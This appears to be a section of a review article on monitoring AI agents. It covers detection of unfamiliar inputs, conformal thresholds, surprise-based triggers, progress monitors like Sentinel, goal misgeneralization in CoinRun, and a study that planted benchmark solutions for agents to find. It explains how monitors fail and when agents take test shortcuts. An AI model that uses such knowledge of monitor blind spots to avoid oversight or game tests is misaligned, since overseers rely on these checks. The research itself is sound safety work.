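The usual way to choose a threshold requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs. The operator sorts the scores of the 200 logged requests and puts the threshold just above the 190th, at the 95th percentile. The detector then flags 5 percent of the logged requests and about 5 percent of new requests of the same kind.

This controls false alarms but not misses. A detector that scored requests at random would also have a 5 percent false alarm rate, but it would catch only 5 percent of the unfamiliar requests.

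*Conformal calibration*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, replaces an approximate false alarm rate, such as "about 5 percent", with a guaranteed upper limit. It needs *n* reference inputs that were not used to fit the score, because scores tend to be too low on the data used to fit them. For a false alarm rate of at most *α*, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest of the reference scores, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up. With 200 reference inputs and *α* = 0.05, the threshold is the 191st smallest score.

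The proof uses ranks. If a new request comes from the same source as the 200, it is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 191st score only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a 10/201 chance, just under 5 percent. The argument works for any score and any data distribution. The guarantee needs at least 19 requests, because with fewer, *k* is larger than *n* and there is no *k*th score to use as the threshold.

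The 5 percent false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 200 requests the operator might have collected. For any one set, the long-run rate will usually be between 2 and 8 percent, and a larger set narrows this range.

The proof assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the old and new inputs were equally likely to arrive in any order. The detector is meant to catch unfamiliar inputs, which violate this assumption, but harmless inputs can also violate it when conditions shift. If the company opens a branch abroad or changes its request template, ordinary requests will score higher than those in the log, and the false alarm rate can rise to any level.

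A detector can raise far more false alarms on new data than on the data used to calibrate it. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) tested a Mahalanobis detector on images from a simulated self-driving car. They ran 20 ordinary drives past stop signs and traffic lights, and 49 drives that each contained something odd, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard. They set the detector's threshold at the 95th percentile of the ordinary drives, so it raised false alarms on 5 percent of those images. On the other 49 drives, it raised false alarms on 37 percent of the images in which nothing odd was in view. The detector's model of normal images came from the same 20 drives as its threshold, so it was probably reacting to streets and backgrounds that those drives had not included.

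An agent's steps are not exchangeable, even without a distribution shift, because each step resembles the previous one and depends on what the agent just did. One remedy is to treat a whole task as the unit and calibrate on the highest score from each of at least 19 past tasks. The 5 percent false-alarm rate then applies to each task rather than each step, which matters a great deal when a task has hundreds of steps.

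### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

An agent escalates to avoid mistakes, but these detectors measure how unfamiliar an input is. An agent can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and still make mistakes on familiar ones.

In the billboard example, the car made an error without an unfamiliar input. Stop signs, billboards and roads are all common, and the car's object detector correctly reported a stop sign, but the car then stopped where it shouldn't have. In the same work, Elhafsi and colleagues tested a robot arm that puts blocks into bowls. It failed about 30 percent of the time on a task it had trained on, with nothing unusual on the table.

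*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026) describes the opposite case. Zhao trained a controller to make a simulated two-legged figure walk, then tested it on a floor with much less friction than any it had encountered. The controller still scored about 935 out of 1,000, so stopping to ask for help would have gained almost nothing.

The driving experiment measured both properties. Besides the Mahalanobis detector, it included SCOD, which estimates how uncertain the object detector is about its own output, and a language model that read a list of the objects in view and reasoned about whether any of them could mislead the car. In the table below, the first two columns of numbers cover the odd situations, and the last two cover the object detector's errors on ordinary drives. For those errors, Elhafsi and colleagues loosened the thresholds of SCOD and the Mahalanobis detector until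 about half of the images the object detector got right set them off.

| Monitor | Odd situations caught | False alarms with nothing odd in view | Object-detection errors caught | False alarms on correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

SCOD caught most of the object detector's errors but missed most of the odd situations, in which the object detector was often right about what it reported. The language model caught most of the odd situations but missed most of the errors. The Mahalanobis detector raised an alarm on a smaller share of the images with errors than of the images without them, so on ordinary drives visual strangeness did not indicate that the object detector was wrong. The 92 percent somewhat overstates performance, because Elhafsi and colleagues counted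 a single alarm at any time while the odd object was in view as a catch, but counted false alarms image by image.

To use unfamiliarity to predict mistakes, theorists have to assume that the two are linked. Plaut describes an algorithm that mostly acts on its own but asks a mentor whenever the current situation is very different from everything it has encountered. He and his colleagues proved that the algorithm's average shortfall relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero over time, even when some errors can't be repaired. The proof assumes *local generalization*, which means that what the agent knows about one situation carries over to similar ones, but less reliably as they become less similar. It also assumes that the agent can compute these similarities perfectly.

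Whether local generalization holds depends on the representation. In Plaut's example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same risk of cancer as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, however, two spots of almost the same size would require different decisions, and a detector that measured distance by size would treat the dangerous one as familiar. A better representation would place them far apart, but the designer would need to know about the jump to build it.

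### The coin that detectors overlooked

The CoinRun agent from earlier learned to run to the right-hand wall because the coin was always there. It is a hard test for a detector because moving the coin changes the input so little. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish this failure from a loss of skill. Changing the contrast of the picture can leave the agent unable to play at all. When the coin is moved, the agent still clears the gaps and avoids the monsters, but it runs to the wall instead of the coin.

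Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether detectors could make such an agent ask for help in time. They trained a second agent as the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the detector fired, the mentor chose the action for that step. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and any other outcome earned 0. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared the methods at equal rates of asking, so that none could score higher just by asking more often.

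Five of the detectors used the agent's own output, including its highest action probability and the entropy of its actions. All five did better than never asking, with no significant difference between them. But the agent mostly asked after reaching the wall and rarely as it passed the coin.

The thresholds came from percentiles on the training levels. A threshold that flagged 20 percent of steps in training flagged very close to 20 percent after the coin had moved, and the same was true at other percentiles. The agent's overall confidence was therefore about the same as before. It was uncertain in a different part of the level, but the share of flagged steps did not reveal that anything had changed.

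The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, which trains a network *f* to place all the reference inputs close to a central point *c* and scores a new input by its distance from that point, ‖*f*(*x*) − *c*‖. It barely beat the detectors based on the agent's output when applied to the raw screen image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels, but it did clearly better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the screen.

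However, an agent that asked for help with a fixed probability at every step did as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than all the detectors based on the agent's output. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests help because they are spread over the whole level, so some of the mentor's guidance arrives before the agent has gone past the coin.

To find out how much better a detector could do, they trained two policies directly on the new levels to decide when the mentor should act, an advantage no real detector could have. Both policies beat every detector by a wide margin, and even beat the mentor playing alone. The policy given the screen image handed control to the mentor on 11.4 percent of steps with the coin in view and never otherwise. The policy given the agent's internal representation did so on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin in view and 13.4 percent without it,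 mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. This is plausible, since the agent could earn full reward in training without distinguishing the coin from its background. If it is right, no detector built on this representation could have flagged the coin's new position. But the evidence is indirect. Asking near ledges worked well, so the policy may have gained little from learning to use a faint coin signal, even if there was one. Training a small classifier to predict the coin's position from the representation would be a more direct test.

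### Why waiting works in CoinRun

Pavel Czempin, Trinh, Plaut and colleagues ran a follow-up, which was still under submission when Plaut described it in 2026. In it, the mentor plays the rest of the level after the agent's first request for help. In the baseline, a coin toss at the start of each level decides whether the mentor plays the whole level.

Ensemble disagreement and both forms of Deep SVDD failed to beat this baseline. The two best methods were simple. One asks for help when the highest action probability falls below a threshold. The other, which Plaut calls a heuristic, asks with a fixed probability *q* at every step and was the random baseline in 2024. The vertical scale of Plaut's results graph runs from 8.2 to 9.6 points out of 10, so even the agent that never asked must have collected the coin in roughly 80 percent of levels or more, presumably because the coin often lay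 in its path. The methods differ by only fractions of the remaining point or two.

The heuristic ignores the screen, but the longer a level runs, the more likely the agent is to have asked for help. The chance that it has asked by step *t* is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵗ. If *q* is 1 percent, the chance is 39 percent after 50 steps and 95 percent after 300. A level in which the agent runs into the coin ends early, often before any request. If the agent misses the coin, it stands at the wall until it eventually asks, and the mentor then walks back to fetch the coin. The mentor therefore mainly helps in levels that have gone wrong.

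This works only because reaching the wall does no harm. The agent loses some time, but the coin is still there. Plaut acknowledges this and suggests changing the game so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. The heuristic would then lose its advantage, since the levels in which the agent goes wrong would also end early. Similarly, a database agent that pursues the wrong goal may delete the records well before the task has run unusually long.

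The same weakness may explain the success of the highest-probability score. In 2024, that score triggered requests for help mostly at the wall, and the mentor took only one step per request, which helps little when the coin is half a level behind. When the mentor plays the rest of the level after a request, asking at the wall is early enough. If this is why the two experiments differ, neither winning method detects the moved coin, and both depend on the agent failing in a way the mentor can still correct.

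*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert and when it should take control back. As with CoinRun, no method was consistently best across the 19 environments tested, which included grid puzzles, video games and a robot arm. All of the methods fell well short of a policy trained with access to the test conditions.

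Danesh and colleagues also describe a way to choose a threshold for conditions that nobody can test in advance. They train a weak version of the agent on only a few of the training tasks, use the real agent as its expert, and keep the threshold that works best for this pair on the full set of training tasks. The weak agent's difficulties with ordinary tasks simulate the real agent's difficulties with new ones. The method requires a rough idea of how badly the real agent will do under the new conditions, and it can't simulate an agent confidently pursuing the wrong goal unless the weak agent happens to make that kind of mistake.

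### When detection is the easy part

Zhao reports nearly the opposite. Zhao tested a controller that uses camera images to make a simulated figure walk, and made the figure's torso three or five times heavier. The controller's average score fell to about 26. To detect the change, Zhao passed short video clips through a network trained to predict its own later representations, reduced the result to 64 numbers, and computed the Mahalanobis distance from the average for normal walking. For a second simulated body, a running cheetah, Zhao replaced the single average with a mixture of 16 clusters.

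With thresholds set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the detectors flagged more than 95 percent of the video from every heavier body, including bodies four, six and eight times the normal mass, which were not used in calibration. The shifted video had the higher score in at least 99 percent of randomly chosen pairs of normal and shifted stretches.

Using this knowledge was much harder. Retraining the controller on the heavier body lowered its score on the normal one by 20 to 50 points, and a single learned correction for all situations lowered the score by about 410. Zhao's best method leaves the controller unchanged and adds a small correction trained for each known shift. This raised the score by a statistically reliable 5 to 8 points, but the controller, which had scored about 26, could still barely walk.

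The contrast with CoinRun has at least two likely causes. First, a heavier torso affects how the whole body moves in every frame, while a moved coin changes only a few pixels. Second, the video shows the controller's own attempts to walk, and a figure that scores 26 out of 1,000 is hardly walking, so the detector may be recognizing the failure rather than the heavier torso. If so, it resembles the CoinRun agent asking at the wall, and these results don't show whether it could give a warning before the fall.

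Zhao's other tests fit this reading, though imperfectly. They used a simpler rule that assigns each stretch of video to the nearest average. When friction was low, this rule classed 99 percent of the video as normal, and the controller was doing fine. When the motors were weaker, the score fell to about 62, yet the rule still classed 46 percent of the video as normal. The claim that "detecting is easy" is therefore well supported for changes in body mass but doubtful for changes in general.

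The detector could also register that something had changed but could not identify what. Zhao tried eight methods to separate familiar increases in mass from new ones, and all of them performed at or slightly above chance. This is a serious problem for a system that must pick its own correction, but it matters less for an agent that stops and asks, because the person or stronger system that answers can work out what happened.

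### Language models and unpublished training data

The training set was known in all of these experiments, but users of commercial language models usually don't know what their model was trained on. Even for the developer, what counts as unfamiliar is ambiguous, because models learn first from a huge body of text and then from a smaller set of examples that shape their behavior. Plaut notes that an input can be unlike the second set and still resemble something in the first.

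An operator can fall back on the agent's own record, as with the 200 logged requests. An alarm then means that nobody has shown the agent handles this kind of input well, rather than that the model has never encountered it. This may even be more useful for deciding when to escalate, but it also produces false alarms. For example, tables with Hungarian column names are new to the log, although the model behind the agent has probably read a great deal of Hungarian.

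Operators also often can't see how the agent's own model represents a request, because many companies offer their models only as a service that returns text. The operator then has to use a separate model to turn requests into numbers. That model may discard the details that would cause the agent to make mistakes, or flag differences that don't affect the agent.

The usual proxy, the model's uncertainty, can be estimated from its highest token probability or from the agreement among several sampled actions. Plaut and two colleagues tested the highest probability with 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models tuned for chat, it did not reliably match the chance of being right, but it tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. A threshold needs only this ordering. If the highest probability were 0.9 for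 every right answer and 0.8 for every wrong one, a threshold of 0.85 would separate them perfectly, even though neither number would match the actual chance of being right.

A language model can also serve as the detector, as in the driving experiment. This requires no reference data because the model already has general knowledge of what belongs on a road. Elhafsi and colleagues used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, with a separate vision system that described each scene in words. On ordinary drives past traffic lights, the monitor raised false alarms on 46 percent of the images, in part because the vision system reported billboards that didn't exist. With correct descriptions, the false alarm rate fell to 15 percent and the monitor caught all 50 unusual situations. Current models can take in images directly, so they don't need a separate description, but they can still misread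 the scene.

In the robot arm experiment, the researchers added an object that resembled the blocks or bowls, such as a spatula with a square purple head next to purple blocks, or an object that resembled neither. The language model flagged 86 percent of the lookalikes and 16 percent of the harmless objects. A conventional detector, which measures how badly a network reconstructs the image, flagged 51 and 24 percent. The language model's verdicts came close to human judgment, but they predicted the arm's failures poorly, because many of those failures had no cause that a person could identify. A monitor of this kind may therefore miss inputs that make the policy fail but would not confuse a person.

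There is less evidence for agents built on language models. Plaut observes that researchers have widely studied the detection of unfamiliar inputs in image classification but have studied it much less in agents, where he sees the greatest risks. He also knows of no systematic study of whether language models pursue wrong goals the way the CoinRun agent does.

Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tested an instruction in place of a detector. They gave 12 language models 144 tasks with simulated tools and told them to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Another language model rated the safety and helpfulness of each run from 0 to 3. On average, safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Only mentioning that quitting was possible raised safety by 0.17. The models evidently recognize some risky situations when told to look for them. But the experiment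 had no threshold that an operator could adjust to a chosen false alarm rate, and its design could not separate the effect of the option to quit from the effect of the reminder to be careful.

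## Detecting results that contradict expectations

The update that changed 40,000 rows would probably pass every detector of unfamiliar inputs, because the agent runs updates like it every week. Only the agent's forecast of about 200 rows shows that something is wrong. Using the forecast takes five steps:

1. The agent predicts the result and records the prediction.
2. It acts, here by running the update in a transaction that it can still cancel.
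3. It compares the reported count with the prediction.
4. If the two are too far apart, it looks for an explanation.
5. It revises its plan to fit the explanation, or carries on if the result was right after all.

An explanation is a hypothesis that would have made the result likely. If the update lacked its branch filter, it changed every customer in the table. If the company merged its branches, the update could have changed almost any number of customers. The agent can tell these explanations apart by counting the customers in the table. A total of exactly 40,000, the number the update changed, points strongly to the missing filter, and a total of 300,000 rules it out.

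### Measuring surprise

The surprise of an observation *o* is −log *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the probability the agent gave to *o* before it acted. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits. An observation the agent was certain of has zero bits of surprise, and each halving of its probability adds one bit. The surprises of independent observations add up, so an agent can keep a running total over several steps.

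Suppose the count in the database example can be anything from 0 to 100,000. The agent spreads 95 percent of its probability evenly over the 101 counts from 150 to 250 and the other 5 percent over the remaining 99,900 counts.

| Result | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 200 rows | 0.95 / 101 ≈ 0.0094 | 6.7 bits |
| 40,000 rows | 0.05 / 99,900 ≈ 0.0000005 | 20.9 bits |

Even a result of 200 rows has some surprise, because the forecast spread probability over nearby counts too. A sensible threshold therefore depends on the forecast's average surprise, or entropy. Here the entropy is 7.4 bits, so the surprise of 40,000 rows is 13.5 bits above average.

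The measured surprise also depends on the shape of the forecast. Under this forecast, 260 rows is as surprising as 40,000. A bell curve with an average of 200 and a standard deviation of 20 exaggerates the difference instead, making 300 rows 18 bits more surprising than 200, and 40,000 rows nearly three million bits more surprising than 200. No agent can justify being that sure it won't see 40,000 rows, since there is always some chance that it forgot a filter.

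### From planners to learned world models

Agents compared results with expectations long before language models existed. In *goal-driven autonomy*, an agent looks for mismatches between the state its plan predicts and the state it observes, tries to explain each one, and may then choose a new goal. The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes one such agent, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). When something unexpected happens, ARTUE reasons backward from the known conditions and effects of its actions to hidden facts that could explain the event, then decides which goals to pursue.

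Such agents can take their predictions from the planner, which needs a description of what each action does. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes a simpler way. The designer lists the expected effects in the definition of each action, as pairs of a name and a value. After the action, a monitor compares these values with the actual state and records any discrepancy alongside the goal it affects, so that another part of the agent can decide what to do. For the database agent, one pair could be "rows changed: 200". The designer can choose the effects that matter most, but the monitor does not check any others, such as which customers changed.

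An agent can also make a comparison before it acts. The planning agents in *R-HTN* (2026) have standing directives, such as staying out of a red zone. Some check only whether they are in the zone now, while others simulate the next few actions in their plan and check whether those actions would take them into it. Simulating ahead can prevent a mistake that can't be undone, but only if the agent's model correctly predicts the effects of its actions.

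Exact comparison is suitable when each action has one definite effect. When outcomes vary, an agent can use a learned *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. The agent usually measures the mismatch as the squared difference between the predicted and observed states. If the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width, this squared error equals the surprise, apart from an added constant and a scale factor.

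Researchers first used this signal to make agents explore. According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), early designs rewarded an agent for observations its world model failed to predict. This led to the *noisy TV problem*, in which an agent keeps watching a screen of random static because it can never learn to predict the static.

### Telling noise from real change

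A trigger based on raw surprise has the same problem. Suppose the agent also reads a counter that is equally likely to show any number from 0 to 40,000. A threshold of 15 bits would work well for the branch update, but it would stop the agent at every counter reading, because each one has 15.3 bits of surprise.

In 2005, the neuroscientists Angela Yu and Peter Dayan distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. *Expected uncertainty* is the unreliability an agent already knows about, such as a service that fails on 30 percent of calls. *Unexpected uncertainty* arises when observations suggest that the rules have changed. One failed call to that service is ordinary, but eight in a row would happen by chance about once in 15,000 tries, so the service has probably gone down.

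Subtracting the forecast's average surprise from a result's surprise removes the expected part. The counter then scores zero at every reading, while a result of 40,000 changed rows still scores 13.5 bits. But the agent can do this only if its forecast includes how much results vary, which a world model that outputs a single best guess doesn't provide.

Another remedy is to measure *learning progress*, the rate at which prediction errors shrink. An agent can't get better at predicting static, so static stops attracting it. Learning progress is less useful as a trigger for stopping, because the agent needs many observations to estimate a rate and may have only one chance to stop. The rate is difficult to estimate even for exploration. In WorldLLM, a system that keeps written hypotheses about its environment, plain prediction error worked better than learning progress.

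*Bayesian surprise* measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If an observation raises the agent's probability that a filter is missing from 1 percent to 99 percent, the surprise is 6.5 bits. A random counter reading scores zero because it changes no belief about the world. Amayuelas and colleagues cite AutoDiscovery, a scientific discovery system that records a language model's belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment and uses the difference to choose what to investigate. The weakness is that the agent must already have the right hypothesis on its list, because a cause that nobody thought of may produce no change in belief.

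The agent can also look again. *Leveraging Conflict to Bridge Cognitive Reasoning and Generative Algorithms* (Raja, Leshchenko and Kim, 2023) proposed a design in which a vision system predicts what it will see next. If the prediction fails badly, the agent takes a second look from a slightly different angle. Suppose it sees a meat dish on a table set for dessert. If the dish is gone on the second look, the agent treats the first sighting as a perception error and carries on. If the dish is still there, the agent searches its memory for an explanation, such as a cuisine with sweetened meat, and starts more intensive reasoning only if it finds none.

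This is a position paper, and Raja and colleagues did not build or test the system. The second look makes sense when errors are independent, since a camera rarely produces the same random error twice. It won't catch a fault that repeats, and it causes the system to dismiss real events that end before the second look. A database agent can repeat a query as a check, but repeating an update would be a new action with its own effects.

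### When nothing surprising happens and nothing gets done

Some tasks fail without any surprising result. A coding agent may run a test, see it fail as predicted, make a small edit and repeat this for an hour. A *progress monitor* checks whether the whole task is advancing. Bailo's Doom signal, which fires after 15 seconds without a new part of the map, is a simple example.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, a system that combines a progress monitor with a faster check for use on robots. The robots' controllers had learned from human demonstrations. A controller plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If it plans 16 movements and carries out eight before planning again, the new plan also covers the remaining eight.

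Sentinel's fast check, STAC, compares the two plans for the same movements. A healthy controller may go left or right around an obstacle, but it shouldn't keep switching. Because a single plan can differ from the next by chance, STAC samples many plans each time and measures the distance between the two sets. It adds these distances up over the run and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold:

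*η* = Σ *D*(earlier plans for the overlap, later plans for the overlap)

Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs, so the limit on false alarms applies to a whole run. They used 50 successful runs for each simulated task but only ten for the real robot. Conformal calibration relies on how a new run ranks against the earlier ones, so ten runs can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

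STAC checks the controller's predictions of its own movements, so it misses a controller that stalls or consistently does the wrong thing. To catch these failures, Sentinel gives a vision-language model the video so far, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model reasons about the robot's progress and answers "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision but fast enough to catch a robot that is standing still.

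The table gives results for a simulated task in which two robots close a box and for a real robot pushing a chair. Most failures in the simulated task were erratic.

| Task and measure | STAC | Video monitor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, failures caught | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| Closing a box, false alarms | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Pushing a chair, failures caught | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Pushing a chair, false alarms | 10% | 0% | 10% |

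The chair results come from ten successful and ten failed runs, so one run changes a figure by ten percentage points. The video monitor helped most in simulated tests where controllers usually failed without moving erratically. STAC alone caught 44 percent of those failures, and adding the video monitor raised that to 93 percent.

The box task also shows that treating unfamiliar inputs as failures causes false alarms. When Agia and colleagues changed the size of the box, the controller still succeeded in 41 percent of runs. Detectors that compared the robot's observations with those from earlier successes flagged every successful run as a failure, while the main version of STAC flagged 7 percent of them. Two other scores based on the controller's own output came within two points of STAC's overall accuracy on the box task, but STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90 percent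 on a task where several movements could be right.

The video mattered too, because GPT-4o called every run a failure when it got a single image instead. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that Sentinel detects failures as they happen rather than beforehand, and that some failures may fit neither of its two categories. A software agent could have a similar monitor that reads its recent commands alongside the original request. This monitor would detect an hour of useless edits but would not prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds.

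### Agents that never write down what they expect

A planner or a world model makes predictions as part of its normal operation, but a language-model agent usually doesn't. Unless its instructions require a forecast, the agent may have no recorded prediction to compare with the result.

The agent may then notice only outright errors. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a common strategy in which the model makes assumptions about missing facts, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the environment rejects an action. In the database example, the environment accepts the update, so an agent using this strategy would continue.

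A language model has expectations in the sense that it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the tokens in a command's output. A developer with access to these probabilities could compute how surprising the output is. But timestamps and random identifiers are very improbable and mean nothing, so this measure has a version of the noisy TV problem, in which random input registers as surprising. Operators of commercial models often can't get the probabilities.

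Some agents already predict results in order to choose actions. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025), the model proposes several actions, predicts the next observation and reward for each, estimates the later reward, and picks the action with the highest total. A designer could have the agent save the prediction for the chosen action and compare it with the actual result, which would take little extra work.

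Suppose the database agent has to write "rows changed: 150 to 250" before it runs the update. An ordinary program can then compare the actual count with that range and stop the agent if it falls outside, so the trigger no longer depends on the model noticing the mismatch. The agent also can't adjust its expectation to fit the result, whereas a model that reads "40,000 rows" before stating an expectation can easily think of a reason why 40,000 is right.

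A written forecast can still miss errors. The agent may write something that almost no result could contradict, such as "the update will succeed". It may also leave out the quantity that goes wrong. If the agent is mistaken about the table, that mistake will distort both the command and the forecast. Requiring numerical ranges reduces vagueness but doesn't help with the other two problems.

There is still little evidence for requiring agents to forecast results. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test in which an agent predicts the outcome of an action before taking it, and researchers compare the prediction with what happens, but they haven't reported any results. Researchers more often expose an agent to something unexpected and observe how it reacts.

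### Planted solutions that agents ignored

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions inside the environments where agents were working on three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of varied command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Verified of real software bugs to fix, and AppWorld of everyday chores to do through simulated apps. In the first two, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, it was an extra command, described in the help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

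They measured two things. An agent *discovered* the solution if one of its commands brought the file name or the help text into view. It *interacted* with the solution if a later command referred to it, whether to read it or to run it. Each agent made ten attempts at each task. If *c* of the *n* attempts at a task include an interaction, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen attempts includes one is

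1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The average of this over all tasks is called interaction@*k*, and discovery@*k* works the same way. With four interactions in ten attempts, a task scores 0.40 for *k* = 1 and 0.67 for *k* = 2.

The table shows the percentage of attempts in which each model discovered the solution, followed by the percentage in which the model interacted with the solution. Command A is a Cohere model that the researchers had trained further on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

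| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 | Command A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2 / 37.1 | 78.6 / 49.9 | 79.7 / 50.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2 / 17.4 | 53.4 / 5.9 | 93.9 / 14.8 |
| AppWorld | 97.54 / 0.53 | 100.0 / 0.3 | 90.8 / 6.3 |

The gap between discovering the command and calling it is widest in AppWorld, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw the help text in 97.54 percent of attempts but called the command in only 0.53 percent. The discovery rate is high because the instructions told agents to open the help text first. The solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5 to 55.9 percent on Terminal-Bench, but only from 40.5 to 43.1 percent on AppWorld and from 45.9 to 46.9 percent on SWE-Bench.

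On Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and Command A each used about 63 percent of the solutions they discovered, while gpt-oss-120b used 46 percent. Engländer and colleagues' conclusion that agents ignore discovered solutions in most attempts, even under the best settings, therefore holds for gpt-oss-120b on this benchmark but not for every model.

#### What changed the rates

More reasoning helped a lot on Terminal-Bench. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b at its three levels of effort:

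| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered the solution | 63.0% | 76.0% | 81.2% |
| Interacted with it | 11.1% | 27.9% | 37.1% |
| Interacted, if discovered | 17.7% | 36.7% | 45.7% |

On SWE-Bench, interaction rose from 0.8 percent at low effort to 17.4 percent at high effort, while on AppWorld it stayed near zero. This is a problem for agents that decide for themselves when to think harder, because an agent working at low effort is the least likely to notice the observation that should make it slow down.

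In all four comparisons on SWE-Bench, by contrast, giving agents a dedicated file editor in addition to a command line made them less likely to use a solution they had discovered. For gpt-oss-120b in one of the two agent programs tested, the rate fell from 18 to 9 percent. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor go straight to editing and look around less.

They also report that the settings that produce the most curiosity produce the best scores on the original tasks. This holds for their prompts but not for the editor, which raised scores while reducing interaction, so exploring can conflict with completing the task.

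Changing the prompt had a moderate effect. With the basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution file in 23.1 percent of Terminal-Bench attempts. Telling it to explore first raised this to 29.3 percent, and telling it to investigate every file it found raised it to 37.1 percent. The main Terminal-Bench results all use the last prompt, so in many attempts agents did not interact with the file despite being told to investigate it.

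Under another prompt, the agent had to pause after each command and compare the output with its expected result. It reached only 30.6 percent. This isn't a fair test of written forecasts, because the agent didn't have to state its expectation until it had seen the output. The prompt as printed also includes an instruction to investigate every file, which makes the low figure hard to interpret.

A reminder at the right moment worked better than any of these general instructions. When the solution file first appeared, the researchers sent the agent a message asking whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task. Interaction rose from 37.1 to 53.3 percent. The designer of a real trigger wouldn't know when to send that message, but the result suggests that a well-timed interruption can help even if it doesn't mention what the agent overlooked.

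#### Training on a narrow set of tasks

Engländer and colleagues trained copies of Command A on different sets of tasks, including one that resembled the broad Terminal-Bench and one from the much narrower AppWorld. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained model solved more tasks on the first try than the broadly trained model (44.2 against 34.5 percent), but it interacted with the solution in fewer attempts (3.7 against 6.3 percent). Given ten tries, the broadly trained model solved slightly more tasks, perhaps because its attempts were more varied.

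The researchers interpret this as narrow training suppressing curiosity. But the study compares two trained models and has no useful measurement from before the task-specific training, because without it the model could solve almost nothing. The study therefore can't show that either kind of training lowered the rate.

The researchers' choice of training examples may also matter, because they kept only the shortest successful attempt at each task. This tends to exclude attempts where the agent stopped to look at something unexpected. Engländer and colleagues suggest a related cause, that what the expert finds in these examples never contradicts its expectations. They tried three ways to train the missing behavior, including removing and restoring files partway through a task, but none increased interaction.

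#### Did using the solution look like cheating?

An agent that has learned not to cheat might see a file called solution.sh and leave it alone on purpose, so the low rates might reflect good behavior rather than inattention.

Engländer and colleagues tested a similar explanation by having GLM-4.7 read the agents' written reasoning after each discovery. It sorted the attempts in which the agent did not interact with the discovered solution into five categories. It found no case in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 suspected a trap, and in at most 4.9 percent of cases did an agent state that it preferred its own approach. In most of the other cases, the reasoning either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it and moved on. The share with no mention ranged from 50 percent for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench to 99.6 percent for GLM-4.7 on AppWorld.

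The five categories didn't include "this would be cheating", so any such thought would have been given another label. A model may also have learned to avoid suspicious shortcuts without writing down why. The reminder and the explicit instruction to run the file, which raised interaction to 95 percent, don't explain why agents had left it unused, because both could have signaled that using the file was allowed as well as drawing attention to it.

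The best evidence against the cheating explanation comes from renaming the solution file. When the researchers called it README.md, gpt-oss-120b opened it in 37.5 percent of Terminal-Bench attempts, almost the same rate as for solution.sh. An agent has no reason to think opening a README is cheating until it knows what the file contains, so inattention is the more likely explanation on Terminal-Bench. In AppWorld, the help text openly offered the answer and the researchers didn't test a neutral label, so reluctance to cheat may partly explain the 0.53 percent rate.

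An agent that never noticed the file also gets the same interaction score as one that noticed it, decided not to touch it and told the user. On a company's systems, the second response may be the best, since running an unexplained script is risky.

#### How far the results carry over

The study doesn't test whether agents react more reliably to a sign of a mistake, such as 40,000 changed rows, than to unexpected help, such as a planted solution. They may, because a mistake conflicts with something they were trying to do.

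Noticing more can also lower an agent's success rate. In one variant, the researchers encrypted the solution and added a file explaining how to decrypt it. Success on Terminal-Bench fell to 37.9 percent, below the 44.5 percent without a planted solution. Some agents may have worked on the decryption instead of the task.

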